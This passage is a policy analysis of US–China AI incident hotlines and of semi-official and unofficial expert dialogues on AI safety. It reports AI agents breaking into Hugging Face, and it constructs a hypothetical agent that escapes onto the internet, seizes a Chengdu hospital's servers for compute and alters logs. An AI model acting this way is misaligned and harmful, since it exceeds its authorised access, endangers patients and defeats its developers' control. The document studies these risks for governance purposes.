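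GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses as well as accidents during training and internal use. It also suggests trying a safe harbour, which would give some legal protection to a company that reports early and candidly. This would help an international line too, because a company that expects a lawsuit will want its lawyers to approve every sentence before it calls the government.

### Which events to pass on

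Once a government has a report, it must decide whether to tell the other country. Experts who spoke to VOA differed on which incidents would qualify. Triolo thought that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would probably trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's threshold but might well be too minor for Chan's.

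A low threshold would produce many notices, and officials might stop reading them carefully. A high threshold would mean that no notice was sent until people had already been hurt. A sensible compromise might be to report minor intrusions in a weekly summary and use the urgent line only when an agent is still active or has reached a hospital, a power grid or a weapons system. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should go quickly to both leaders.

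According to Stan, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as threats to national security. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese technology news site, describes an unresolved dispute over who would decide whether a threat was serious enough for an alert, and says that China does not want one side to set the threshold alone. Neither government has confirmed this account, but the problem is real, because a government that judges its own incidents can decide that an embarrassing one does not qualify.

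The same commentary retells a CNN report of an event that no obvious definition of an AI incident would cover. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst realised that the intelligence was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the story is true, an AI error nearly caused an armed confrontation even though no model escaped or attacked anything. The commentary suggests that the episode led to the new channel, but American officials were already discussing such a channel in May, before CNN published the story.

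Bessent has spoken of each country warning the other about incidents involving its own models, but that description can be hard to apply. A criminal in a third country, unknown to either government, might download a Chinese model and run it on rented American servers. Lee and Hedlin note that developers lose most of their insight into how people use a model once they have published it. Beijing could truthfully reply that it did not know who was responsible.

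### Who sends the notice, and who answers

Neither side has publicly named an office to run the line. Bessent's Treasury negotiated the American side of the agreement, but a finance ministry is an odd place to receive urgent technical warnings. Triolo suggests that technical staff could work from the existing AI safety institutes (the government bodies that test advanced models) or from new regulators. Lee and Hedlin put the yearly budget of the American testing body at only $15 million, about a sixth of its British counterpart's. An office that must answer at any hour would need more people and the phone numbers of every large developer and cloud company.

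The procedure after a notice arrives is equally unsettled. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. He argues that one country might therefore mistake a technical event for an attack. A useful agreement would at least specify how soon the receiving office must acknowledge a message and when the sender must provide an update.

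### An agent in a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an autonomous agent, and the agent gets onto the internet and into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. It is trying to get computing power, not to harm patients, but it overloads the servers that hold their test results. All times below are local.

| Time | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The hospital loses access to test results, and staff go over to paper | The same |
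| 02:15 | Technicians find traffic from American servers and altered logs, but no demand for money | The developer sees its agent making strange connections, stops it and calls a duty officer in Washington |
| 02:35 | Chinese cyber officials suspect a foreign intelligence service and warn other hospitals, some of which disconnect | The duty officer sends Beijing a notice with the addresses involved and the times when the agent started and stopped |
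| 03:00 | Security officials ask for permission to break into the American servers and see who is behind the attack | Beijing's office matches the addresses with the hospital's logs and asks which other networks the agent entered |

The danger in the middle column is that American officials may mistake China's response for an unprovoked attack. If Chinese investigators break into the American servers, the cloud company that owns them will report a Chinese intrusion to Washington, where officials may know nothing about the hospital.

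The right-hand column is optimistic because it assumes that the developer catches its agent within fifteen minutes. After Hugging Face, it seems more likely that Beijing would have to ask first and Washington could only reply that it was checking with the companies. That reply might still persuade Chinese officials to wait a few hours before retaliating. It would be more persuasive if the sender could add that no American agency was involved, but a duty officer at a civilian office may not know what the intelligence services are doing.

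Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt the American explanation. American intelligence services do break into Chinese networks, and "our AI got loose" would be a convenient excuse for an operation that had gone wrong. The explanation would be easier to believe if it included details, especially ones a real attacker would want to keep secret, such as the full list of servers and how to shut the agent out. A warning that arrived before the hospital had noticed anything would also be hard to dismiss as an excuse.

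If instead a Chinese AI agent entered an Ohio hospital's network, American officials might suspect that the Chinese military had used a company as cover, and that Beijing was requesting logs to learn how American hospitals defend themselves.

### What older lines achieved

Moscow and Washington set up their hotline in 1963 because messages between them had travelled so slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. One of Khrushchev's letters to Kennedy took about twelve hours to arrive in full. The hotline carried text rather than voice, which gave each side time to translate and think. Its best-known use, which resembles the hospital case, came in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, during the Six-Day War. President Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders would not think the Americans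 were joining the war.

In 2013 the United States and Russia extended this kind of arrangement to cyber incidents, through a telephone line between the White House and the Kremlin and an existing link between their nuclear risk centres. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The message arrived but Russia continued to deny responsibility, which shows that a reliable channel may not change the other side's behaviour.

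The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 did more because it contained rules of conduct. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other, which sometimes caused collisions. The agreement banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships, required captains to signal their intentions and made the two navies meet every year to review incidents. Serious incidents became rarer, though this may be partly because relations were improving generally at the time.

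An AI agreement of the same type might require both countries to make developers test hacking agents only on computers with no route to the internet. The line agreed in September includes no such requirement. It can limit escalation after an accident, but it does not by itself raise safety standards, because developers can be as careless as before if someone reports the result. Notices might raise standards indirectly by showing developers that they have underestimated a danger, but governments would have to pass the lessons on to companies, and they may prefer to keep the notices secret.

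The record of military contacts between the United States and China is less encouraging than the Soviet one. The two countries have had a consultation agreement on safety at sea since 1998, but when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone senior in Beijing. The defence ministries set up a direct line in 2008. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused the American defence secretary's request for a call. China said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

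Military contacts have since recovered. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November 2026 in Washington, and officers reviewed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air from 18 to 20 November in Shanghai. The memorandum on accident prevention that Beijing revealed after Xi's September visit was still unfinished. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American administration. The public accounts of both meetings do not mention AI, but the officers in these groups already know their counterparts, which is not true of the AI line.

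### Why a government might not use it

A notice could reveal a model's capability, which could intensify competition, according to some of the race models. Triolo thinks that how long the line lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The sender can leave out the model's name and method, and give only the addresses, times and countermeasures. This makes the notice safer to send but less convincing, because it leaves out some of the evidence that the event was an accident. That seems acceptable for an urgent warning, since the other side mainly needs to stop the agent and a full explanation can follow later.

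Governments could also use the line to lie. In 1962 Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who served as a private channel to the Kennedys, passed on assurances that Moscow was sending Cuba only defensive weapons, while Soviet ships were delivering nuclear missiles. A state could attack a power grid and send a notice blaming a runaway AI agent to delay the response. But it could tell the same lie through an embassy, so the line adds little danger unless officials trust it more than they trust diplomats. The receiving office should therefore check technical claims against its own logs, and should never delay defensive measures because the sender calls the attack an accident.

 

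In a crisis, one side may also refuse to answer, as China did in 2023. Chinese officials have long compared crisis lines to seat belts that encourage people to speed. They argue that if Washington is confident it can explain a collision, it will send more ships and aircraft close to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". The seat-belt argument partly applies to AI, since a government that trusts the line might worry less about risky tests at home. It is weaker when neither government ordered the action, because refusing to discuss a runaway AI agent does nothing to deter it.

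Regular use would make silence less likely. Operators of the Moscow–Washington hotline exchanged test messages every hour, so both sides knew it worked and was staffed. The two AI offices could exchange test messages daily and practise on small accidents that embarrass nobody. Neither government has announced plans for such tests or exercises.

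## Semi-official dialogues

A government that formally proposes something like an incident channel risks a public refusal. At a Track 1.5 meeting, where officials sit with outside experts and speak only for themselves, they can find out beforehand how the other side would react. Two such dialogues have enough of a public record to compare. One is between Americans and officials of the Chinese Communist Party, and the other is between governments that are already friendly.

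### How a meeting works

A think tank or university, often with a partner in the other country, usually sends the invitations to a semi-official dialogue and addresses them to individuals rather than ministries. An official normally still needs her superiors' permission to attend. They may let her speak freely, tell her to keep to existing policy, or ask her to find out something specific, but they do not authorise her to negotiate.

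Suppose a Chinese official wants to know whether the US government would accept an incident channel that excluded military systems. She could tell the meeting that she has no instructions but wonders whether a civilian channel would interest anyone. She could also let a Chinese academic raise the idea and watch how the Americans react. If they like it, her ministry can propose it through diplomats. If they don't, or if somebody leaks it, the ministry can say she was thinking aloud. The Americans cannot tell whether the idea came from the minister or from the official herself, and if the Chinese government later denies knowing about it, they have no text to cite.

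Each official writes a private report for her own ministry, separate from any summary the organisers publish. These reports may well be the most important product of a meeting, and outsiders almost never see them.

Officials can also use the trip to do official business. The Asia Pacific Initiative, a think tank in Tokyo, co-hosted a Track 1.5 meeting on security in Northeast Asia that the American and Chinese officials responsible for Korean affairs attended. The two officials also held a government meeting there, which the State Department announced in a press release.

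### The Asia Society and the Chinese Communist Party

Since 2023, the Asia Society, a non-profit organisation in New York, has held a Track 1.5 dialogue with the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, which handles the party's foreign relations. The first meeting was held online in October 2023. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese Communist Party's diplomatic arm in 'candid and constructive' meeting* says Chinese state media reported that the two sides had discussed communication and managing differences, but did not elaborate. About 30 people attended the second meeting, in Beijing in June 2024. The Chinese summary of it, as reported in *Urgent, key issues discussed in China-US dialogue* (Zhou, 2024), does not mention AI, although the two governments had held talks on AI in Geneva a month before.

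By the Chinese numbering, the third meeting took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026, with about 40 participants. It was at least the fourth if one includes a closed-door session in New York in January 2024 with a delegation of Chinese party and government officials, which the Asia Society (2024) described as part of the same dialogue.

It is unclear whether any serving American official attended the August meeting. Feng (2026), in *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*, wrote that government officials from both countries attended, but listed only Chinese officials. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) described the Americans as strategic and business figures and named John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees. World Journal's *中美1.5軌對話 中喊：恪守不衝突、不對抗底線* (2026) also named Kevin Rudd, the society's president and a former prime minister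 of Australia.

If these lists are complete, the meeting was semi-official only on the Chinese side. Chinese officials could test ideas on well-connected Americans, but nobody there could do the same for the US government, which could receive any message only second-hand. Other American organisers have managed a more even mix. In about 2013, USIP took Pentagon and State Department officials to two Track 1.5 dialogues in Beijing.

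#### How much of it concerned AI

Chinese accounts of the August meeting give AI different amounts of weight. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* reported that state television, while the meeting was still under way, listed AI among the topics, alongside political trust and trade. *中美举行1.5轨对话 围绕新时代中美务实合作交流* (2026), from the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, closely follows the party department's press release. In it, Liu Haixing, the head of the department, names trade, health, agriculture, tourism, culture, law enforcement and local government as fields for more cooperation, but not AI. AI comes up only in a list that the release attributes to Thornton and other American delegates.

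In English, Xinhua attributed a very similar list to "representatives" without giving their nationality, which made AI look like a shared request. Two days later, the agency gave AI even more prominence in a longer feature, *中美1.5轨对话聚焦“建设性战略稳定”* (卢, 2026), which described AI safety as one of the key topics. The feature supports this with a proposal by a non-resident fellow of the Asia Society that the two countries build guardrails together and defend jointly against misuse of AI. It also quotes Richard Nixon's grandson, a director of the Nixon Foundation, who mentioned AI among several areas for common ground. It quotes Chinese participants on health, sport and orchestral music, but not on AI.

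AI appears to have been one of about six subjects, and the Americans seem to have done most of the pushing to discuss it. Nobody has published how long that discussion lasted. If six subjects had shared an eight-hour day equally, AI would have had 80 minutes, or two minutes for each person in the room. That is enough time to establish that both sides regard AI as dangerous, but not to work out what counts as an incident.

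The Asia Society does not appear to have published its own account of the August meeting, so the Chinese versions cannot be checked against an American one. Its account of the January 2024 session was just as general. It reported "frank and constructive discussions" of geopolitics, politics, economics, technology and culture, and named the leader of the Chinese delegation but none of the American participants.

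This leaves the Chinese hosts in charge of the public record, and they have an interest in what it contains because Beijing wants Washington to accept its description of the relationship as one of "constructive strategic stability". China Daily (2026) carried a Xinhua report that the American delegates agreed that both countries should act on this consensus and guard against risks from AI. The Americans may well have said so, since Trump had accepted the phrase in May, but the report doesn't show which point they cared about more.

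State television also claimed that earlier meetings had produced "a range of concrete proposals", but identified none. Unofficial groups sometimes disclose much more. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) contains joint recommendations and names the delegates. It came out of an off-the-record Track II dialogue on the digital economy, which covered AI and semiconductors. A serving official would probably need her government's clearance to sign such a text, since foreign readers would take her signature as government approval.

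The dialogue does offer access to senior Chinese officials. The day before the meeting, the American delegation met Wang Huning, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu also met Thornton and Rudd, though the notice from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with Co-Chair of Board of Trustees* (2026), does not mention AI. A group of AI researchers visiting Beijing on their own would be unlikely to get either appointment.

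World Journal described the August meetings as preparation for Xi's visit to Washington in September, when the two governments announced the incident channel. There is little reason to credit the dialogue with the channel, because the presidents had already agreed in May to hold official talks on AI, and the US Treasury negotiated the details. The party department held a similar event, the US–China Political Dialogue, a week before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. Liu spoke again, and Xinhua again called the exchange "candid, in-depth and constructive". The report by Anews (2026) does not mention AI, which the two presidents discussed a few days later.

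### The Forum for Cooperation on AI

Two think tanks, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, run a dialogue for governments that already cooperate. Brookings describes the dialogue's regular participants as high-level officials from seven governments and experts from industry, civil society and universities.

| | Asia Society dialogue | Forum for Cooperation on AI |
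|---|---|---|
| Governments | China; American officials not clearly present in August 2026 | Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US |
| Meetings | Three by the Chinese count since October 2023, at least four by the Asia Society's | 29 by the end of March 2026 |
| Subject | The whole US–China relationship | AI policy only |
| What becomes public | Short summaries, mostly Chinese | The topic of each meeting, and reports by the organisers |

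The forum held 15 of its dialogues between October 2022 and March 2026, about one every three months, so officials can return to a subject after their governments have acted on it. Participants discussed technical standards in Asia and across the Atlantic, AI strategies in Africa and Latin America, and how the EU planned to check whether AI products meet its rules. In May 2025 they discussed the G7's reporting framework, under which developers describe how they manage risks, and their first reactions to it.

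In an October 2023 exercise, participants ranked the areas where governments most needed to cooperate and discussed which international initiatives, if any, looked promising. Such a discussion would be awkward for officials at the G7, because someone who represents her government at one of those initiatives cannot easily dismiss it in a formal session.

The forum has discussed safety less than its name might suggest. Only two of the 15 dialogues were mainly about AI safety institutes, both in 2024. The three most recent dealt with the adoption of AI and national control over it, the energy used by data centres, and the unequal distribution of AI's economic benefits. Agreement on these subjects would not stop a developer from cutting its safety tests short.

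The organisers turn the discussions into reports with recommendations, at least one of which resembles what governments later did. In 2021 the forum proposed that governments agree on a common, technology-neutral definition of AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, revised its own definition in November 2023, and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both use very similar definitions. Shared definitions make it easier to compare rules and harder for a company to escape them by relabelling its product. However, this change would probably have happened without the forum, because the OECD had been promoting a definition since 2019 and many companies and governments wanted the EU to follow it.

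The same report proposed an agreed list of "red lines", starting with uses of AI such as social scoring by governments. The EU has banned social scoring, but the seven governments have not adopted a joint list. This recommendation would have done more to prevent a race to the bottom, because governments would have had to give something up together.

The forum worked on safety institutes alongside governments that had already made up their minds. Officials discussed the institutes on 9 May 2024, twelve days before all seven governments declared in Seoul that they would connect them, and again in November 2024, just before the network's first meeting in San Francisco. Such preparation is useful because delegates arrive knowing one another's objections. But the forum's public list does not show who attended or what anyone changed as a result, and no government has publicly credited the forum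 with a decision.

### AI Safety Connect

AI Safety Connect, founded by Nicolas Miailhe, gathers governments, companies and researchers every six months, at the international AI summits and at the UN General Assembly. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) is a largely machine-generated record of a public session in New Delhi in February 2026. The speakers included Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, and ministers from Singapore and Malaysia. None of the listed speakers represented the American or Chinese government.

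The speakers disagreed about what to do first. Cormann prioritised transparency and incident reporting, and thought a common reporting framework might grow into an international response centre. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, wanted a slowdown because he saw the "cut-throat race" between the leading laboratories as the main danger. He added that investors could do little about it, since a company that lost one source of funding would easily find another.

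A minister on a public stage speaks in an official capacity, so this session was closer to a conference than to a Track 1.5 dialogue. The organisation also held a closed workshop that week and private discussions with senior people from industry, and Miailhe promised to publish the findings. Attendance is well documented, but no government's or company's decision can be traced to these meetings. The research priorities that Singapore planned to update and the OECD's reporting framework each had their own official sponsors.

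### What officials bring and what they cost

Critics of mixed meetings usually say they combine the faults of the other two tracks. Officials keep to their governments' positions, as they would on Track I, and experts become cautious because officials are listening. The experts' caution can be the worse problem, because an academic who depends on the state for funding or permission to travel is unlikely to contradict a senior official in front of foreigners, and may say less than he would at a private dinner.

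There are signs of this in the Asia Society dialogue. When the society's scholars visited Peking University two days before the June 2024 meeting, three officials from the party department accompanied them (Ma 2024, *Delegation from the Asia Society Visits IISS, PKU*). Chinese professors thus met their American guests in the presence of the dialogue's official host. Liu's speech in August 2026 mostly repeated phrases that Chinese leaders had already used in public. 卢 reports that participants spoke freely and that many overran their time, but speaking at length does not show that they were frank.

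People who organise or defend these meetings reply that they are worth holding because officials take part. Xinhua's feature presents the format as balancing free discussion with the ability to get ideas into policy. Zhang Tengjun, of a think tank attached to China's foreign ministry, told Zhou that it lets policymakers "convey authoritative information" in an unofficial setting. USIP had the more ambitious aim of getting its Beijing dialogues quickly past "intractable official government statements".

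Zhang's argument is in tension with USIP's. If officials come to convey authoritative information, they deliver their government's position, and the other side learns little that it could not have read. But a prepared statement is more informative when someone can ask what it means. An American expert could ask whether "human control" of a weapon requires a person to approve each target, and an official who refused to answer would at least show that the point was sensitive. Officials can also take good ideas back to their ministries, even if they say nothing during the meeting.

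This defence holds only if the officials present work on AI. A party department that specialises in foreign relations can pass on a message about AI, but it cannot say how a Chinese laboratory tests its models or whether the industry ministry would let the laboratory share the results. The Forum for Cooperation on AI is better placed, because everyone comes to talk about AI and the governments have less to hide from one another. The officials who attend also have many other places to meet, so they would lose less if the forum closed.

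Organisers can reduce the drawbacks of having officials in the room by bringing them in later. Experts could meet alone on the first day, and officials could join on the second to hear proposals presented without attribution. The officials would miss the debate behind the proposals, including who objected and why, but the experts could argue without officials listening.

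## Unofficial expert dialogues

Track II groups exclude serving officials, so no participant can say what a government would currently accept. But they can start before governments are ready to talk. American and Chinese experts began a regular dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019, four and a half years before officials from the two countries held their first talks on AI, in Geneva.

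An unofficial dialogue series needs a donor, a partner institution in the other country, a place to meet and participants whom officials will listen to afterwards. It also needs subjects that participants can discuss without getting into trouble at home. The Brookings Institution and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing run the best-documented example.

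### How Brookings and Tsinghua built theirs

After Tsinghua's annual World Peace Forum in July 2019, which included a session on governing AI, Brookings approached Fu Ying, the chair of CISS and a former Chinese vice foreign minister, about a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, gave this account in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a public discussion of the dialogue by members of both teams. The two teams had held 11 rounds of the dialogue by then.

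According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the meetings. Minderoo's founder, the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, says he wants to prevent an AI arms race. Because the funding is private, neither team depends on the other's government. But donors have their own aims, and a series that relies on one or two of them may end when they lose interest.

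The teams meet in third countries so that neither has to travel to its rival's capital. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, stresses the value of dinners and private conversations between sessions. The teams had only a few months to get to know each other before the dialogue moved online during the pandemic, but he thinks those early meetings made the online rounds much easier.

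Both teams have links to their governments. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, was the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden. CISS draws on a pool of more than 20 Chinese experts, who also meet among themselves between rounds. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that CISS also does research commissioned by Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. The Americans can therefore call former colleagues, while the Chinese have current clients in government and may not want to contradict them.

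For the first few years the teams published nothing. Meserole believes this made the conversations less pressured and helped the two sides trust each other. The lack of publications also means outsiders have only the participants' accounts of those years.

### Memos, scenarios and definitions

Before the early rounds, each side sent the other memos explaining how it understood particular topics. Meserole thinks the most important ones were about the ways AI systems fail. If American planners believe that Chinese engineers don't understand these failures, they will expect China to deploy weapons without safeguards, and may decide that America must do without them too. A competent Chinese memo on these failures removes that reason for abandoning safeguards.

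Meserole says the memos helped participants answer people who wanted to rush military AI into service. This is a direct attempt to stop a race to the bottom by changing what each side expects of the other. But Meserole does not name any weapon that either military tested for longer as a result. A rival can also understand a danger and still take the risk.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote many of the dialogue's scenarios. The first were simple hypotheticals meant to get people away from prepared remarks. To her surprise, the teams were able to discuss AI and nuclear weapons almost from the start. She wrote the scenarios so that either country could have had the accident. Later, when the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side and tried to stop a conventional war from escalating after an AI made a mistake.

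The two sides took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices showed what it feared most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cybersecurity, came away thinking AI would give commanders better information faster, but would also create uncertainty that could lead to escalation. He concluded both countries should hold back from using it in battle. However, players in such a game know from the scenario that the incident was an accident, which real commanders would have to work out for themselves.

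The dialogue's main publication is a glossary, which came out in August 2024. At the ninth round, in Munich that February, the teams discussed its first six entries: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, and human–machine interaction. They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published and did not try to write shared ones.

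This was less ambitious than agreeing on common terms, but more honest about the differences. Dong Ting of CISS says that when the teams discussed "meaningful human control", they wanted to understand why their definitions differed. Xiao says they took encouragement from the UN Security Council's five permanent members, all nuclear powers, who published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks.

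Brookings also lists some shared understandings on military AI. Weapons that use AI should comply with international law, particularly the principles that attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain. These weapons should operate under "appropriate" human oversight or control. Humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle Biden and Xi later endorsed. The first two understandings leave most of the difficult questions open, since two armies can both promise appropriate control and mean different things by it.

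The teams made less progress on confidence-building measures. Xiao blames declining trust and fierce competition over technology, and says every new round of sanctions made it harder to talk. Ryan Hass of Brookings has the impression that his Chinese colleagues are more sceptical than his American ones that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive soon, or at all. Dong attributes this partly to philosophy, since she thinks Chinese tradition treats intelligence as something people build up through experience and never complete. She also says Chinese companies concentrate on practical applications. The second explanation seems stronger, since Western researchers disagree just as much among themselves. People who don't expect AGI have less reason to race towards it, but also less reason to accept limits on it.

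By summer 2026 the members also worried about terrorists and criminals using AI to make biological weapons or break into computers. R. David Edelman, an American participant who used to work in government, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. He argues that officials have no time to spend a hundred hours on one problem, so they need outsiders to develop ideas that governments can adopt or disown. Hass admits that progress has been "very jagged" and that some rounds seemed to achieve nothing.

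### The accident that nobody believes

Another group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024, around the same time as the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* is based on interviews with two American participants. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The other was a former senior official who did not want to be named.

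The former official says the Chinese participants preferred to start with broad principles, and that the Americans used scenarios to move the talks to details. In one role play, a weapon belonging to "Green-Land" or "Blue-Land" kills the other country's pilot, and the country responsible has to show that an algorithm made the mistake. The players quickly realized that nobody would believe such a claim unless that country had already done a lot of work on safety and transparency.

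An army has a selfish reason to test its weapons properly, whatever its rival does, because good records would give it some chance of persuading the other side that an attack was an accident. Most of the incentives in the race models discourage such testing.

The group had moved on from definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons to standards for testing military AI. Neither country is likely to let the other investigate an accident involving its weapons, so the group worked on standards for what an investigation should include. With these standards, each side could trust the other to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed. The Americans hoped to finalise the testing standards in Thailand.

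The talks were sometimes tense. The former official recalls a discussion of acceptable error rates in which a Chinese participant suggested a safety level of 75%. When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, the participant asked, perhaps as a joke, whether that meant one dead American. Even ordinary words caused confusion. Shanahan found that what Americans called a "system" might be translated as "platform" in Chinese, and that the two sides understood their differences only after writing down their definitions.

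The American team met Pentagon officials before leaving for Thailand and planned to see them again afterwards. Briefings can also be informal. The former official describes talking to old colleagues "over a beer" and hoping the Chinese participants did something similar. A Track II group can brief only its own government and usually cannot tell what the other team reports back.

### Five statements by scientists

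The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) aim to persuade governments and developers everywhere, and publish a statement after each meeting. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell founded the series in 2023 with Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that organises the meetings, accepts no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the series' own record, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

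| Meeting | Main concern | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of advanced AI | Coordinated research and regulation, and measures to "rein in reckless competition" |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | A ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
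| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a "global public good" | International plans for emergencies, proof from developers that their systems are safe, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people or escapes their control | Compulsory safety tests and monitoring, red lines that an international body can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and the misuse of biology | Protection for critical infrastructure, stronger safeguards on leading models, and better ways to test them |

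The first statement, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, asked governments to restrain competition but did not explain how. The Venice statement came closer to explaining this by proposing an international body that could eventually make market access depend on compliance with global standards, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. A developer that cut corners would then lose customers, and that loss might outweigh what it gained by being faster. But the plan depends on governments agreeing to exclude their own companies' products, which the scientists could not promise.

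At least one leading developer has crossed a red line that the scientists proposed. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which shows that the company had built a system that could carry out a cyberattack. Two years earlier, the scientists had asked governments to prohibit the development of such systems.

The latest statement concerns a much nearer danger than the earlier ones. In it, the scientists warn that people with minimal technical skill will gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and that biological misuse is not far behind (Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026)). They met at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April (Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026)), so the forecast cannot be judged until the spring of 2027. Both governments fear attacks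 by terrorists and criminals, so they may find this subject easier to take up than a general slowdown.

In Beijing and Venice the scientists first talked among themselves, then presented their proposals to senior officials or policymakers on another day. The organisers report that Chinese officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. In Shanghai the scientists also met executives of Chinese technology companies, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had private meetings with Chinese officials. However, officials can show polite interest in a Nobel laureate's views without committing to anything.

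The signatures show that prominent scientists in both countries can agree on what to fear. They are weaker evidence of what scientists in general believe, because most people who attend such meetings are already worried.

### Commercial and European dialogues

The National Committee on US–China Relations has held a dialogue on the digital economy with Chinese partners for years. The dialogue aims to reduce friction in trade and technology, and AI is one of several subjects. The eighth round took place in Beijing at the end of October 2025, and its AI recommendations are more specific than those of most other groups.

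The delegates wanted the United States and China to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025)). They also proposed a high-level dialogue about losing control of AI, in which leading laboratories and safety experts would take part without being "subject to bilateral pressures". They thought official talks should concentrate on testing methods that produce comparable results, which they considered more realistic in the short term than identical standards.

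A ban on attacking data centres could prevent a dangerous crisis, but it would not slow a race, since it would protect the computers both sides are racing with. A separate dialogue on loss of control would address safety more directly, but it would probably not escape bilateral pressure, because governments decide who gets a visa and what a company may disclose.

The delegates also noticed that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, while Americans use "AI security" mainly for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, cyber operations and loss of control. A Chinese and an American official could therefore both endorse "AI safety" while thinking of different dangers.

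The same agreement proposes that both governments permit chip exports for uses that do not affect national security, and that Chinese robotics firms run pilot projects in American factories. An American official who likes the safety proposals might distrust them because they come with commercial ones. But combining the two gives each government something to gain.

CISS has also held a series of dialogues with European experts, together with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. They met four times in 2024 and 2025 to identify the risks of military AI, find confidence-building measures and look for ways China and Europe could work together on governance. Participants came from think tanks, universities, international organisations and technology companies.

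In one scenario, software that advises commanders mistakes a civilian ship for a military one, and the countries involved have no agreed way to sort out the error. In another, set in a land war, an AI weapon does something unintended, and responsibility could lie with the people who designed the algorithm, the operator, or the commander who was supposed to supervise them. Participants proposed slowing some AI-assisted decisions so that people have time to think. They wanted countries to deal first with technical problems such as bias and unreliability, and to exchange information about incidents and vulnerabilities.

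Tsinghua CISS published a short summary of the results in April 2026. It contains no definitions that a government could adopt and does not specify which countries should share what. An army that slowed its decisions would also need to know that its opponent was doing the same, and the summary does not address how it could know this. The series was new, however, and its proposals are about as general as the principles the Thailand group says it started from.

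### Topics that are safe to discuss

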